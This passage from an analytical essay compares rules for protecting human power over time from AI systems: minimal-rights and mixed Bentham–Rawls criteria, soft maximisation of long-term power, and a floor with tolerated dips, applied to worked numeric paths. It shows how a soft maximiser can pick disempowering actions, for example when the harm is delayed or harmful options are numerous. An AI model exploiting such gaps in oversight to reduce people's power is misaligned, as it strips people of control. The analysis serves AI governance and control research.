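Society may trade these rights against welfare while setting their levels, but afterwards no generation may fall below those levels, however much others would gain. Long and Martinet derive the formula from five axioms, two of which are easy to dispute. One is that the value of rights can be measured in the same unit as welfare and added to it. The other, continuity, rules out giving rights absolute priority. Someone who thinks that no amount of welfare could justify weakening people's ability to switch a machine off would reject both.

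In Solow's resource economy, if θ is zero, the planner maximises discounted welfare and consumption falls towards zero. If θ is positive and consumption is one of the rights, the floor is positive too, because raising it slightly above zero affects only people so far in the future that discounted welfare barely falls. Consumption then reaches the floor after a finite time and stays there. If θ is high enough, the floor is the most that the economy can sustain with the resource it is allowed to use, and every generation consumes that amount, even though W still discounts the future.

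Long and Martinet don't say how high θ must be, but we can calculate it for the earlier example, in which people can sustain a consumption of 3.49 a year. Suppose consumption is the only right, R is the utility of the floor, and W is the discounted average of utility. If everyone consumes slightly less than 3.49, the savings are worth 129 times the yearly cut at the prices of the constant path. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the best time to spend them is around year 42, which raises the average by 1.33 units for every unit the cut takes away. The net gain in welfare is 0.33, so lowering the floor is worthwhile only if 0.33 × (1 − θ) is greater than θ, which requires θ to be below about a quarter. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the threshold is about 0.61. A fairly modest weight on rights can therefore lead to the same constant consumption and stagnation as maximin.

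Martinet's earlier criterion left out W and simply chose the best achievable combination of rights. In Solow's economy, this always leads to constant consumption.

For human power, the rights could be a minimum level of P and a minimum level of power that people would keep if AI systems stopped working. Unlike a non-decline constraint, these rights would allow people's power to rise from 10 bits to 14 and later return to 10, so people would have no assurance that gains will last.

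Putting more weight on rights can lower some floors. Long and Martinet show that once consumption is constant, a small increase in θ, the weight on rights, lowers guaranteed consumption and increases the amount of the resource that society preserves. Consumption counts twice in the formula, as a right and as the source of welfare, and a higher θ shrinks its contribution to welfare. A society that puts more weight on rights might similarly guarantee a lower level of P and give more protection to what people can do without AI.

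### Giving the worst-off generation extra weight

The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion of Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long ranks paths by

(1 − θ) · (λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …) + θ · (lowest u)

where u is each generation's utility and the λs are discount weights. With θ = 1 this is maximin, and with θ = 0 it is discounted utilitarianism. If the only minimal right is a minimum level of utility, Long and Martinet's formula reduces to this one.

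Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long defend the mixture by imagining that family lines, rather than individuals, choose the principles of justice. A family line resembles a single person, who may reasonably discount their own later consumption. But it also consists of many people, and the least fortunate of them have a special claim.

They illustrate the effect of the weight with an economy that has capital but no exhaustible resource and starts with half the capital a discounting planner would eventually build up. They set θ to one half. The next table gives consumption as a percentage of the discounting planner's long-run level.

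| Criterion | First generation | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 89% | 89% |
| Mixed, θ = 0.5 | about 83% | 100% |
| Discounted utilitarian | 71% | 100% |

Under the mixed criterion, consumption stays constant for about five generations while capital builds up, then grows. It overtakes the maximin level after about eight generations. A higher θ raises initial consumption and lengthens the constant phase, which lasts forever only in the maximin limit.

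Under the same formula, this economy escapes stagnation at any θ below 1 but the resource economy does not, because their returns on investment differ. In the poor economy without a resource, the return stays above the discount rate for as long as people remain at the maximin level, so a small sacrifice can eventually produce gains of any size, even after discounting. In the resource economy, the return falls towards zero as capital accumulates, which limits the gains from a sacrifice. Whether a mixed criterion would free human power from stagnation therefore depends on whether the return on investment in new means of control stays high enough, which nobody has measured.

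The criterion also permits long declines. If the economy starts with one and a half times the planner's long-run capital, consumption begins 28 percent above the planner's long-run level and falls for almost sixteen generations. It then stays about 0.5 percent above that level. A non-decline constraint would forbid this decline. People who started with a great deal of power could lose most of their advantage in the same way, keeping only a slightly higher floor.

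Distant generations have little influence unless they are the worst-off. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a gain in a thousand years gets about 0.00004 times the weight of the same gain today. The minimum protects those generations from ending up at the bottom, but the criterion gives almost no reason to make them better off than that.

### Softly maximising long-term power

Heitzig and Potham analyse a system with no constraint at all. It chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

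2^(β_r · Q(a)), where Q(a) = −log₂ (expected value of 2^(−L(next state)))

Q(a) is long-term power after the action, with an allowance for uncertainty. The parameter β_r sets how strongly the system favours actions with higher Q. An action whose Q is one bit higher is 2^β_r times as likely, which is twice as likely if β_r = 1 and 1,024 times if β_r = 10. At β_r = 0 the system acts at random, and as β_r grows without limit it always takes the best action. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because the world model may be wrong and because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Full maximisation could drive those aspects to undesirable levels.

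Even outside the viability kernel, the system always has an action to choose, and it can accept a temporary sacrifice or a temporary gain. But people lose the guarantee against decline. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a system may shift power from one time to another, but they doubt that this is clearly undesirable, since it happens only when it raises L. This offers little reassurance to the people who lose power, since they may die before the gain arrives.

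The parameter η determines how much gain at one date is needed to offset a loss at another. Without discounting, it takes 2^η years at one bit above today's power to make up for one year at one bit below. That is two years if η = 1 and eight if η = 3. A higher η increases the number of years needed, but a long enough gain can still offset the loss.

The random element also means that the system will sometimes choose a worse action. With β_r = 10, a system choosing between a good action and one that is half a bit worse takes the worse one about 3 percent of the time. If the same choice comes up a hundred times, the chance that it takes the worse one at least once is 95 percent. The risk also grows with the number of bad options. If 1,024 actions are each one bit worse than the best one, the system is as likely to pick one of them as to pick the best. A constraint would exclude harmful actions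 no matter how many there were.

Heitzig and Potham argue that delay doesn't weaken the system's aversion to disempowerment, because it subtracts the same amount from every Q and leaves the differences unchanged. This is true if the delay multiplies every discounted sum by the same factor. But if people have ordinary power during the delay, that period adds the same amount to every sum and makes the sums more alike. Suppose one of two actions would irreversibly reduce people's power from 10 bits to 5, with η = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and β_r = 10. If the drop comes after 300 steps, the system picks that action about once in 10,000 choices. If it comes after 1,000 steps, the system picks it 49.7 percent of the time.

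### A floor with tolerated dips

Designers could instead keep a fixed floor and state in advance how far power may fall below it, for how long, and the highest acceptable probability of a deeper or longer fall. A hospital could then switch off its AI system for a day to test its doctors, and inspectors could take a month off for training.

The closest counterpart in economics is the *time of crisis*, the time during which a society fails to meet its constraints. Martinet suggests minimising it when no path can meet them from the start. But limiting the length of a crisis doesn't limit its severity. In the town that needs five inspectors, cutting their number to three for a year causes a one-year crisis. Having all six trained people teach for that year causes a crisis of the same length, but leaves nobody to check the water supply.

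A limit on depth separates the two. If power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inspectors, a drop from five to three loses 0.74 bits and a drop from five to two loses 1.32. A rule that allows a loss of up to one bit for up to one year would permit the first and forbid the second. It would also forbid a permanent drop to four inspectors, which is shallower but lasts longer than a year.

The rule also needs to limit how often power can fall below the floor. Otherwise a system could keep people one bit below it every other year and comply each time. The rule also has to state the period that the probability covers, since small yearly risks add up.

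Different people are suited to setting these numbers. People who run hospitals or water supplies can use trials to help establish how long a dip can last before it does permanent damage, since this is partly a factual question. How much loss people should have to bear and what risk of a worse loss is acceptable are political questions, which a legislature that answers to the people affected should decide. The company that owns the AI system should not set any of the numbers, because looser limits would give the company more room to pursue other aims. The estimated probability of a worse loss should not come only from the system's own world model.

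Later generations are affected but can't vote. A legislature could partly protect them by making the limits easy to tighten and hard to loosen, for instance by requiring an election before any loosening takes effect.

### The four paths compared

The next table applies these rules to the four paths, A (10, 10, 10, 10), B (10, 9, 14, 14), C (9, 10, 11, 12) and D (10, 12, 10, 10). The discount factor is 0.74 per generation, θ is 0.5, and welfare is the discounted average of P. For the minimal-rights score, the lowest P and the lowest power without AI help count equally as rights. Suppose the lowest power without AI help is 8 bits on A, C and D but 4 bits on B, whose late gains depend on machines. For soft maximisation, each path is a single action whose outcome is certain, η is 1 and β_r is 10.

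| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-decline | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Floor of 10, no dips | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Floor of 10, dips of up to 1 bit for one generation | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Minimal rights (score) | 9.50 | 8.82 | 9.32 | 9.77 |
| Mixed Bentham–Rawls (score) | 10.00 | 10.07 | 9.57 | 10.27 |
| Soft maximisation (probability, rounded) | 8% | 14% | 2% | 77% |

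All three rules that rank the paths put D first, although the non-decline constraint rules it out. Since D is never below A, any rule that counts all the levels of power and nothing else must rank D above A. A reason to reject D has to come from something other than those levels, such as the hardship of losing what people are used to.

Path C, by contrast, never declines, but it ranks last under two of the rules and third under minimal rights, because its weakest generation comes first and discounting gives the first generation the most weight.

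B's ranking differs most between the rules. It comes second under the mixed criterion because its later gains outweigh the dip, and it would come first if θ were below 0.37. It comes last under minimal rights because of what would happen if the machines failed. Soft maximisation accounts for such a failure only if the world model includes one. A higher η also makes the system less likely to choose B. At η = 3, the system chooses D about 96 percent of the time, A about 4 percent, and B almost never.

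The results also depend on what happens after the fourth generation. If each path stays at its final level forever, which is 14 bits for B, then B comes first under the mixed criterion and soft maximisation picks it 84 percent of the time. D still scores higher under minimal rights, by 9.69 to 9.25.

The tolerant floor accepts all four paths, so it can't decide between them by itself. If the permitted depth were half a bit, it would reject B and C. Designers could combine the floor with soft maximisation by applying the probability formula only to actions that respect the floor and its permitted dips. The probabilities of many harmful options could then not add up to a large chance of choosing one, provided that the world model correctly classified those options as harmful.
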